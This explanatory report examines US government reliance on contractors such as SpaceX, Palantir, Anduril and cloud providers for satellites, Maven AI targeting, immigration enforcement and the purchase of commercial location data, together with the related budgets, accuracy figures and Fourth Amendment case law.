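SpaceX carried out nearly 94 percent of American orbital launches in 2025 and roughly 90 percent so far in 2026, according to *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026), which uses data from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Most of those launches carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so the figures are a poor measure of how the government's launches are divided. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025, far more than its planned share, largely because ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, was late.

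SpaceX has also become a major builder of military satellites. On 26 May 2026 the Space Force awarded it $2.29 billion for the "backbone" of the Space Data Network, a group of low-orbit satellites that will carry data between sensors and weapons around the world. Three days later it awarded SpaceX another $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft, drones and cruise missiles.

Both awards are other transaction agreements (OTAs), though news reports often called them contracts. The data network award is a fixed-price order, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Advances Space Data Network Backbone for Global Warfighter Connectivity*, so SpaceX should bear the cost of any overrun. It has to deliver a "fully operational prototype" by the end of 2027. The Space Force chose SpaceX for the tracking award from a pool of companies it had already selected, and the satellites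 should be in service by 2028, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*. "Prototype" is a loose description of an operational network, but the label could let SpaceX move on to production without competing again.

The Space Force says it awarded both agreements competitively, but SpaceX had a long head start on the data network. The project began as MILNET, a little-known programme shared with the National Reconnaissance Office. Albon (2025), in *Space Force rethinking plans for proliferated satellite communications*, reported that SpaceX was already under contract to supply MILNET's satellites, terminals and operating support. At the time, the Space Force was proposing to pause purchases of its own communications satellites, which several companies were building, while it considered MILNET instead. Air & Space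 Forces Magazine's *USSF Gives SpaceX $2.29 Billion for 'Backbone' of New Data Network* cited earlier reports that SpaceX was MILNET's only contractor. The Space Force may have held a real competition in 2026, but it named no other bidder.

Other companies have received smaller awards. The Space Force is paying five of them, including Amazon and Northrop Grumman, $12 million each to connect their systems to the network. It is also paying Rocket Lab, STR and an unnamed company a total of $615 million for other ways of tracking aircraft.

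Congress still controls most of the money. The fiscal 2026 budget included $277 million for MILNET, and the Space Force has asked for $3.1 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX wins $2.29B to speed Space Force’s LEO communications ‘backbone’* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Space Force wants another $7 billion to start buying the tracking satellites, and that this money also depends on Congress.

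Space Systems Command did not say in either announcement who will own the satellites. If the government does, it will have gone back to owning a system, though SpaceX designed that system and knows best how to run it. If SpaceX does, the military will be paying to develop a service it does not own.

### Did buying the service save money?

The best evidence of savings comes from launch, where the Air Force compared two suppliers' prices for similar work and found a gap of about 40 percent. SpaceX's low prices were also partly due to earlier public spending. NASA helped pay for the development of Falcon 9, and in 2008 it gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to deliver cargo to the International Space Station, soon after the company first reached orbit.

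The argument for buying communications as a service is that other customers pay most of the cost. US agencies provided about $3.7 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about a fifth. The government's share would be nearer a quarter without Musk's social network X and his AI company xAI, which are included in the total. That year SpaceX spent $4.2 billion on equipment and facilities for its communications business, more than US agencies paid the company for all its services. It is hard to imagine Congress paying for 9,600 satellites to give the armed forces fast internet, but the military can now use a network of that size.

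This argument is weaker for the tracking satellites, because households and airlines have no use for a system that follows cruise missiles. SpaceX can still save money by using Starlink's production methods and its own rockets, but the government is the only likely customer and will have to pay nearly all the cost.

SpaceX also needs the government less than Iridium and Space Imaging did. Those two companies might not have survived without government money, which gave officials a strong bargaining position. SpaceX earns about four-fifths of its revenue elsewhere, so the government gets a network that others have largely paid for, but the company would survive the loss of government business.

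## Data analysis: Palantir, Project Maven and the cloud

The satellites that the Pentagon owns or rents produce far more pictures than its analysts can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Analysts also receive drone video, radar tracks, intercepted calls and written reports, many of them in their own format and on their own computer system. Palantir's main business is software that brings such data together. The Pentagon now uses this software to choose targets, and it runs on other companies' cloud computers.

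### How the software works

Palantir sells Gotham mainly to armed forces, intelligence agencies and police, and Foundry mainly to businesses. Both depend on what the company calls an ontology, a model of the things an organisation deals with and the relationships between them. Palantir's *Core concepts* compares the Foundry version to a set of tables. A table of aircraft corresponds to a type of object, each row to one aircraft, and each column to a property such as age or home base.

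An intelligence unit might have three separate databases: a checkpoint log of number plates, a set of interview reports, and a list of places where soldiers have found weapons.

1. The software connects to each database and draws in its records.
2. Engineers decide what each record describes. A row in the checkpoint log becomes a sighting of a vehicle, with a time and a location. A row in the weapons list becomes a place.
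3. The software links objects that share a value. If an interview report names the owner of a car, the car and the owner are now connected. An analyst can start from a weapons store, see which vehicles passed it that week and find out who owns them.
4. Administrators set who can see what, down to single rows and columns. An allied officer might see the vehicle but not the informant's name.
5. Users act on what they find. An analyst might mark the vehicle for surveillance, and the software passes that instruction to the system that schedules drones.

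An AI model can work with the same objects and carry out the same actions. According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, the model gets its permissions from either the person it is working for or the project it belongs to. Gotham also has tools for people, such as a digital whiteboard that shows how a suspect's contacts and movements are connected, according to Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public*.

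Most of the labour goes into the second step, because someone who knows the data has to work out when columns with different names mean the same thing. The government can keep its original records if it leaves Palantir, but a new supplier would have to rebuild the mapping, permissions and actions. That job grows as more offices add their own.

### Soldiers ask for Palantir

Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and others started Palantir in 2003. The company received about $2 million from In-Q-Tel in an early funding round and built its first product for intelligence analysts. An early Palantir brochure argued that people are best at spotting patterns and computers at managing huge amounts of data, so software should let analysts explore the data themselves.

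Army units in Afghanistan began asking for Palantir's software in place of DCGS-A, the Army's own intelligence system and later the subject of Palantir's lawsuit. Colonel Harry Tunnell requested it in January 2009, six months before he took a brigade to Kandahar. The Washington Times (2012) reported that it arrived in February 2010, after the brigade had suffered heavy casualties and its tour was nearly over. In July 2011 Brigadier General Christopher Haas, a special operations commander, asked for $2.5 million to buy Palantir and called it "mission critical". *Special ops troops using flawed intel software* (2015), an Associated Press story published by Philstar, reported that six special operations units had requested the software by 2015, and that all six said existing systems did not meet their needs.

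The Army disputed this evidence. In internal documents obtained by The Washington Times, officials implied that contractors had ghost-written the requests. Critics also accused the Army of altering a test report to make Palantir look worse, but an investigation ordered by the Army's chief of staff cleared the Army. "We are not fighting Palantir," Major General Harold Greene told reporters in December 2012, according to Inside Defense. Pentagon officials added, correctly, that DCGS did more than Palantir. It handled intercepts and drone video as well as databases, so comparing its cost in billions with Palantir's in millions was unfair.

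But ghost-writing could not explain why so few people used the Army's system. A Senate committee report, quoted in The Washington Times (2012), found that only 115 analysts in Afghanistan were using its cloud-based analysis tools after years of development. Fortune put the system's cost at nearly $6 billion over 16 years and described units that left it unplugged under desks. Palantir thought it could supply the whole Army for about $100 million a year. Nobody published a controlled comparison, so the case for Palantir relied on soldiers' accounts and their low use of the Army's system. This was reasonable evidence that the Army should have tried Palantir's product, but not that the product could do the whole job.

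### Project Maven

In 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a small team, which became known as Project Maven, to bring artificial intelligence into military operations. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, led it. Its first task was to find objects in drone video, because cameras were recording more than analysts could watch. The team used computer vision programs trained on labelled images. For example, people mark the trucks in a set of images, and the program adjusts itself until its marks match theirs. It can then mark trucks in new video. Training one such model could take 10,000 labelled images.

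Google worked on Project Maven at first but withdrew in 2018, and Palantir took on a larger role. Many companies besides Palantir were involved. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, developed Maven's software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She found at least 21 software and AI companies working on it. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies in and dropped them as needed, in 90-day cycles that each ended with soldiers trying the result. For some tasks the team hired two or more companies at once and compared their work. At different times it had two user-interface designers, two cloud providers and several makers of computer-vision models.

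About 70 percent of the money came through an Army research announcement, a broad call for proposals that let the team set goals instead of fixed requirements. Some companies worked before they had a contract or at a loss, which investor-backed firms can afford more easily than small ones. Palantir began as one of ECS's suppliers and came to share the lead with it, as the main provider of the interface and of the software that passes a target from one desk to the next. The Pentagon had kept its suppliers competing while it experimented, but competition narrowed once soldiers had a product they liked.

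### From a drone's camera to a proposed target

That product is the Maven Smart System, which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated at a Palantir event in March 2026. Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked under trees.

1. The video joins the other data coming into the system. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.
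2. A computer-vision model picks out the launcher and puts a yellow box around it on the screen.
3. An analyst checks the box and accepts or rejects the label. Accepting it takes a few clicks and creates a "detection", a record that others can use.
4. The analyst compares the detection with other information on the same map, such as radar tracks and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. A language model can summarise reports from the area or look for patterns in earlier detections.
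5. The analyst sends the detection into a workflow, where it becomes a proposed target. Staff then check that it is a lawful target and decide how urgent it is.
6. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, by time to strike, distance and fuel.
7. An officer with the authority to do so approves or refuses the strike. Afterwards the system stores the assessment of the damage.

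Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. A person still has to confirm the label, propose the target and approve the strike. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" that misled viewers into thinking AI was running the war in Iran. The official said it would be "a big deal" if the Pentagon began commanding strikes through the system, instead of using it to find targets for people to review. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official declined to say whether the system would become the centre of the department's command network.

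### How fast, and how accurate

The best-known measure of Maven's speed comes from Probasco, who reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell for urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise, but did not run its own test or explain how the corps compared the two cells. The corps was working against practice targets in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war with the computers of the time. Some of the gain must come from twenty years of better networks and sensors, but these cannot easily explain a hundredfold difference, so Maven probably did reduce the number of people needed.

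Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to strike or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did that and each decision needed only one person, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Toh and Ayoub (2026) warn in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, that operators may become too willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations. Having only 72 seconds would make it hard to question them.

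Figures from the 2026 war with Iran are larger but harder to interpret. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and bombs and the amount of planning before the war, and nobody has published how much each factor contributed. The totals also don't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

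The published accuracy figures are mostly for the computer-vision models:

- A week into the first combat trials, the model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.
- In tests that the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps.
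- Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle and not dusty ground. This figure is from Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as reported in the review *Point, click, destroy*.

These results come from different models, years and tasks, so they do not show that Maven got worse. The Philippine result is the most useful because it shows that a model trained in one landscape can fail in another, so a single accuracy figure means little. Snow and tanks without turrets caused similar problems in Ukraine. The soldiers Probasco interviewed knew this, and when they noticed accuracy falling, they switched the algorithms off or worked with the developers to fix them. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it does not measure the quality of those decisions.

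Without a record of which strikes relied on AI, the Pentagon could not tell whether its error rate in a real war rose or fell as the pace of strikes increased. The United States may not be keeping such a record, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The article raises the question in connection with an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which Iranian authorities say killed more than 165 people, most of them pupils. Evidence increasingly points to the United States as responsible, but it is not publicly known whether Maven played any part.

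### A programme with lasting money

Maven's software spread through the armed forces before it had a settled place in the budget. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, at first for five commands. A year later, when more than 20,000 people were using the system, it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun.

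On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so officials no longer have to find money for it in other accounts each year. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this "as permanent a position as a program can get". Probasco told DefenseScoop that the designation was not strictly necessary, but was a signal to the armed services to start organising training and maintenance. She thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and worried that the new status might stifle it.

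The budget request is much larger than earlier spending. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives these sums for the account that pays for the software, along with related engineering and cloud computing:

| Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2025 | over $103 million planned |
| 2026 | over $240 million planned |
| 2027 | over $2 billion requested |
| 2028 to 2031 | over $1.9 billion a year projected |

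More than $1.5 billion of the Pentagon's 2027 budget request is for widening access to Palantir's Maven Smart System. Congress can still refuse or reduce the request. Part of the account goes to other companies that build applications to run on Maven, so these sales to the Pentagon depend on Palantir's product.

Feinberg also moved all Maven contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). If the Pentagon spent $1.5 billion a year on Maven, this one product would use three-quarters of the agreement's $10 billion ceiling in five years, half the agreement's maximum length. The ceiling was a distant limit in 2025, but the Pentagon could reach it under these plans.

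Maven's uses are widening too. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Replacing them saves money and spares users from copying data between screens, but it also removes the tools staff would have gone back to if Maven failed or Palantir's terms became unacceptable. Palantir's 2020 filing to sell shares listed "becoming the default operating system across the U.S. government" as a goal, according to *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020).

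These systems need data as well as software. In 2026 CSET, Probasco's research centre at Georgetown University, studied how similar tools could help resupply artillery units with ammunition and plan daily air missions. In both cases the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Only the government can order those units to share it, so Palantir also depends on the Pentagon's cooperation.

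### New firms in charge of army systems

Two Army programmes show that Palantir and Anduril have moved from supplying software to leading whole systems. The first is TITAN, a truck-mounted ground station that collects data from satellites, aircraft and drones and suggests targets for long-range weapons. In 2024 Palantir beat RTX, one of the five primes, and received $178.4 million to deliver ten prototypes. In September 2026 the Army ordered eight more, paying Palantir $127 million and Anduril $65 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). L3Harris, an established defence contractor, is working for Palantir on the order, whereas in most of the weapon programmes that GAO studied, the newcomers were the subcontractors.

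The production order works out at $24 million per station, compared with about $18 million for each prototype, although the two orders may not cover the same equipment and services.

TITAN also shows how loosely officials describe human control. Major Dell Barnes, a product manager on the programme, compared the analyst's job to looking for one needle in a basket of needles. The software discards irrelevant targets and presents the most likely ones, and the analyst approves or rejects each before it goes to a unit that can fire. But Barnes said there would always be a human "on the loop", which normally means that a system can run by itself within limits while a person watches and can step in. Requiring an analyst to approve every target is stricter, and the Army will have to decide which rule it means.

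The second programme is Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new network for passing data between sensors, commanders and weapons. For nearly a year Anduril and Lockheed Martin developed rival versions of its common data layer, the software that everything else connects through. The Army chose Anduril in June 2026, and in October awarded it a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The first stage, worth $162.8 million, extends the network to I Corps, which commands Army forces for the Pacific, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. The Army called a July test in the Mojave Desert a success, but soldiers had to cool overheated equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and some of their new drones could not yet connect to the network.

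When it announced the award, Anduril said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system. Its software is meant to let the Army add other firms' sensors and weapons without rebuilding the network. That would make those firms easier to replace, but not Anduril, because they would all have to connect to the common layer it supplies. The contest with Lockheed Martin gave the Army a real choice before it committed itself, which it did not have when it gave Microsoft the production agreement for its headset.

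### The cloud underneath

Cloud providers rent out storage and processing power in their data centres to run software like this, so a customer can use a thousand machines for an afternoon without buying any. During the war in Ukraine, Maven's cloud bill for giving Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets was $1 million a month.

The CIA made the first big commitment to the cloud in 2013, when it gave Amazon a contract worth up to $600 million to build a private cloud for the intelligence agencies. IBM protested, but the Court of Federal Claims let the award stand. The deal showed other agencies that an online retailer could handle secret data, and it gave Amazon experience with classified work that its rivals lacked.

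Five years later the Pentagon acknowledged that its "disjointed" information systems were not keeping up with its need for data and AI, and planned to buy commercial cloud services. It wanted a single provider for the JEDI contract, arguing that several would be harder to manage and connect. Awarding everything to one company gave the losing bidders a strong reason to sue. Oracle challenged the competition, and after Microsoft won in 2019, Amazon alleged that President Trump's hostility towards its founder, Jeff Bezos, had affected the decision. A judge stopped work on the contract in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying its needs had changed, and no court ruled on whether Trump had influenced the award.

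In December 2022 Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon won places on JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The four companies compete for individual orders and can receive up to $9 billion in total. Including every large provider removed most of the reason to sue.

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said its procedures followed government requirements, and within days it announced that engineers in China would no longer work on Pentagon systems. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a review of cloud suppliers, and in August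 the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit at the company's expense.

The Pentagon got the practice changed quickly, as a customer with alternatives would expect. But it did not announce that it would move any systems to Amazon, Google or Oracle, perhaps because Microsoft had already given way. Moving would also have been slow. Databases, security controls and tools for managing users differ between providers much more than storage and basic computing do, so engineers would have had to rewrite parts of each system and officials would have had to approve its security again.

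Splitting the contract therefore made the four companies compete for new work and let the Pentagon change suppliers if it was willing to spend the time and money. The Pentagon still could not quickly replace any of them for systems already in use.

The Pentagon now wants some computing of its own. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the department could not train AI models on classified data in commercial data centres, and that a shortage of secure computing was one of its biggest problems. The department has asked Congress for $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Mazol described data centres that the government would own and contractors would run, so the Pentagon would keep the buildings and machines if it changed contractors.

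## Surveillance software and the sale of personal data to the state

Software that links a rocket launcher to the vehicles around it can also link a person to a car, a home and a phone. Federal agencies use such software to look for terrorists, investigate crimes and deport people, and much of the data originates with private companies. Companies may hand over data because a law or court order requires it, build surveillance tools under contract, or sell agencies data they collected for another purpose, usually advertising.

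Public arguments often run these together, although the company's freedom to refuse and the limits on the agency differ in each case.

| Relation | Can the company refuse? | Main limit on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Only by fighting the order in court | A judge approves the order or the programme |
| Building a tool | Yes, by not taking the contract | Purchasing rules, privacy law and the agency's own policies |
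| Selling data | Yes | Mostly the agency's own policies |

### Compulsion: what Snowden revealed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the National Security Agency (NSA), where he worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. One was a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Other documents described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine internet services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple.

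An NSA slide described PRISM as collecting "directly from the servers" of these firms, but the firms denied giving the agency such access. A federal privacy board later supported their account of the method, reporting that the government sends a company an identifier, such as a target's email address, and the company must hand over the matching communications. Yahoo challenged the demand in a secret court in 2008 and lost. Documents unsealed in 2014 showed that the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply.

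The firms had more reason to complain about another programme, in which the NSA and its British counterpart secretly copied traffic between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad without requesting it from the companies. The firms responded by encrypting those links, suing for the right to publish how many secret demands they received, and lobbying for new limits on surveillance. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records.

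PRISM operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. US intelligence agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with a target, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but a court had approved a year of collection in March, so companies must keep complying until about 17 March 2027. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some lawmakers feared companies would stop handing over data while challenging the law, although people on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

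The government says that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The NSA needs the companies' help to obtain this information because the messages are stored on their computers. But the companies have little bargaining power as long as the law compels them to cooperate. Their main freedom is in how they design their products. A company that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them has no readable text to hand over, though it may still hold records of who contacted whom.

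### Total Information Awareness and what outlived it

In early 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office to look for terrorists in everyday records. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, ran it. He thought that people planning an attack leave a trail of visas, flights, rentals and purchases, and that software could search many databases for such patterns without starting from a known suspect. DARPA called the project Total Information Awareness and hired contractors to build a prototype.

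DARPA's Total Information Awareness project caused an outcry when the press noticed it late in 2002, both because of its name and because the Pentagon might search through ordinary people's purchases. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness the next spring, but the opposition continued. In September 2003 Congress cut off the money and closed most of the office running the project, though a secret annex to the law let work on some tools continue for use in foreign intelligence.

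After Congress stopped DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme, National Journal reported in 2006 that two central parts had moved to a research office serving the NSA, under the new names Basketball and Topsail. The move meant that agencies could use the technology out of public view. DARPA had also paid for research on protecting privacy, including software that would log every search, but that work reportedly ended with the programme.

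Palantir was founded in 2003, the year Congress closed the Total Information Awareness project, and critics have called it the project's private successor. John Poindexter, who had led the project, met Palantir's founders early on, but there is no public evidence that the company inherited any of its software. Palantir's product also works differently, because each customer connects its own records and a person usually starts from a question. This design was easier to defend politically, since each agency could say that it was only making better use of data it already had.

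### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks. In 2014 ICE hired Palantir to build a case management system for its criminal investigators. In April 2025 the agency added $30 million to an existing Palantir contract for a new system, ImmigrationOS, to support deportations. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists its main functions as helping officers choose and arrest people for removal, tracking who leaves the country voluntarily, and managing the logistics of deportation.

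ICE awarded Palantir the ImmigrationOS contract without competition. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the agency cited an "urgent and compelling need" and said that only Palantir could do the work without unacceptable delay. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* quotes its other reasons, which were that the company's software was already processing ICE's data and already had security approval, which can take months. ICE's earlier purchases from Palantir had therefore become a reason to buy from it again. A renewal in September 2025 raised the total to about $60 million.

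The sums have grown since:

- **Whole department, February 2026.** An agreement signed by DHS (2026) lets its agencies order up to $1 billion of Palantir products and services until February 2031. It committed no money at signing. HigherGov lists the award as full and open competition, with one bid, and shows $104.9 million obligated by about June.
- **ICE, April 2026.** One order under that agreement accounts for $86.3 million of the total and runs until May 2027, according to Voidly's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a copy of the federal spending record.
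- **Case management, June 2026.** ICE paid about $45.8 million to modernise its investigators' system.
- **Visa screening, October 2026.** ICE cancelled a planned competition for a five-year support contract worth $5 million to $10 million and decided to move the records behind visa checks onto Palantir's Foundry.

The last two come from Tang (2026), *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*. ICE's written justification for the visa decision gave no cost, timetable or comparison with other suppliers, and did not mention how anyone would check the records during the move. In 2022 the department's inspector general found that 13 of 120 sampled visa files lacked enough support for the analysts' conclusions. All three of the resulting recommendations were still open in October 2026.

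Palantir's work has also spread beyond ICE. Mathews (2025), in *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform*, reported that the company was building a platform for U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles visa and citizenship applications and had begun referring people to ICE.

ICE's own attempt to build an analysis platform is the best evidence that it can no longer do this work alone. Its investigations branch spent more than $150 million on the platform, called RAVEn. By August 2026 the inspector general had found that agents in six of eleven field offices had largely stopped using it, and ICE was shutting it down. Tang concludes that using a platform that already works was the sound engineering choice. That is reasonable, but RAVEn's failure shows only that ICE could not build such a system itself. Another company, Steampunk, was already running the visa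 system, and the cancelled competition would have shown whether it or anyone else could do the job at a better price.

ICE officers could still make arrests without Palantir, but they would lose the ability to use many data sources at once to choose targets and to follow thousands of cases through to deportation. ELITE, an app Palantir built for ICE, draws on data from government agencies and private suppliers to produce a file on each target, score how reliable the information is and map where the targets are. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, found that ICE plans to pay the data company LexisNexis millions more for records to feed into a Palantir platform. Because one company sells the data and another supplies the tool, neither has to answer for the whole system.

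### Anduril's border towers

Border surveillance also shifted from a custom system to a finished product. In 2006 the government hired Boeing to build a "virtual fence" of cameras, radar and sensors along the Mexican border. It cancelled the project in 2011 after spending about $1 billion to cover 53 miles of the border in Arizona.

Anduril, founded in 2017, built its surveillance tower before offering it to the border agency, Customs and Border Protection. The tower runs on solar power and needs no permanent crew. When its radar detects movement, a camera turns towards the source and software classifies it as a person, a vehicle or an animal. An agent gets an alert with the location on a map only after this step, whereas the older towers needed someone to watch the video.

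The agency tested the towers in 2018, made them a permanent programme in 2020 and planned for 200. Anduril announced its 300th in 2024 and said the towers covered about 30 percent of the southern land border. Watching those areas with patrols instead would take many more agents. The agency also has towers from Elbit and General Dynamics, so Anduril is easier to replace at the border than Palantir is at ICE. Congress made replacing Anduril harder in the July 2025 law that gave the Pentagon extra money. The law also provided about $6 billion for border technology, but barred spending it on towers that the agency had not tested and accepted as autonomous. The Intercept reported at the time that only Anduril's towers had passed.

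### Sale: from a weather app to an agency

Many phone apps ask for the user's location. Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, traces two main routes by which that information reaches data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information:

1. A broker pays an app's developer to include a small piece of its code. The code sends the phone's location to the broker, sometimes even when the app is closed.
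2. When an app has space for an advertisement, an automated auction sends details of the phone, often including its location, to many possible advertisers. Brokers that take part can keep those details even if they do not win the auction.

Larger brokers combine data from several suppliers and sell access to it. Agencies then buy a subscription, often through a contractor.

The data usually comes with an advertising number and no name, but a name is easy to find. An agency that buys access to records for a town can draw a circle around a clinic, see which phones were there on Tuesday, and follow one to the house where it is kept every night. It can then look up the address in property records to find a name.

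Customs and Border Protection, ICE, the Secret Service and military agencies have all bought from companies that sell personal data. In 2020 the website Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought a tool for searching phone locations. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data covering phones inside the United States, and that its staff had received permission to search the US data five times in two and a half years.

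In January 2024, Wyden released letters showing that the NSA was buying records of Americans' internet traffic. The records show which computers connected to each other and when, but not what they exchanged. The NSA said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

The fullest official criticism came from a panel of outside advisers to the director of national intelligence. Its report (ODNI, 2022) covered what officials call commercially available information. Intelligence agencies treated this as a kind of public information, like a newspaper, and so regulated it lightly. The panel thought this no longer made sense, because brokers sold information on nearly everyone that the government could once have obtained only by investigating a particular person, if at all.

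The panel first recommended that the agencies find out what they were buying, which earlier attempts had failed to establish from purchasing records. It also asked for common standards on buying and using the data, and for stricter handling of the most sensitive kinds. It did not recommend a ban, since it thought the data clearly useful, and foreign intelligence services could buy it too. But it warned, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that the data could increase the government's power to peer into private lives "to levels that may exceed our constitutional traditions". Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, told a podcast that if the agencies had collected some of this information by traditional methods, "we'd keep it in a safe", The Record reported.

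In its follow-up, ODNI (2024) accepted that combining large amounts of data can raise serious privacy concerns, even if each piece seems harmless. Its new rules added safeguards for sensitive data but still let agencies buy it. Artificial intelligence makes combining such data much easier, and the AI company Anthropic has cited these purchases in refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance.

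### Why a purchase needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover records a person had voluntarily given to a bank or phone company, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to apply that rule to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. It reasoned that these records were too revealing and that customers do not truly choose to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it is on. Police therefore generally need a warrant to make the company hand them over.

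The government's lawyers argue that *Carpenter* does not apply to purchases because it concerned data that a company was compelled to hand over. The Constitution does not stop a private company from collecting data or selling it, the user gave the app permission, and the agency is buying something that other customers can also buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data, and a senior Pentagon official later said he knew of no law that required a court order. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that most government bodies that had considered the question had decided that buying data was a valid way around the Constitution's limits.

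The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids phone and email companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but lets them pass many of those records to private buyers. It does not cover most app developers or data brokers, so a broker can sell an agency records that a phone company could not.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Resch, compares the government's purchase of location data to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for the key to a tenant's home. The comparison is legally apt because courts have long held that a landlord cannot consent to a search on a tenant's behalf. But it assumes that people keep a right to privacy in location data after an app has collected it, which the government disputes.

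The Supreme Court strengthened the critics' side of that dispute on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones near the bank. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of location records from Google was a search. It rejected the argument that users had given up their privacy by switching on location tracking, since Google had prompted them repeatedly without explaining how often or how precisely it would track them. Apps that supply data brokers seek users' permission in much the same way.

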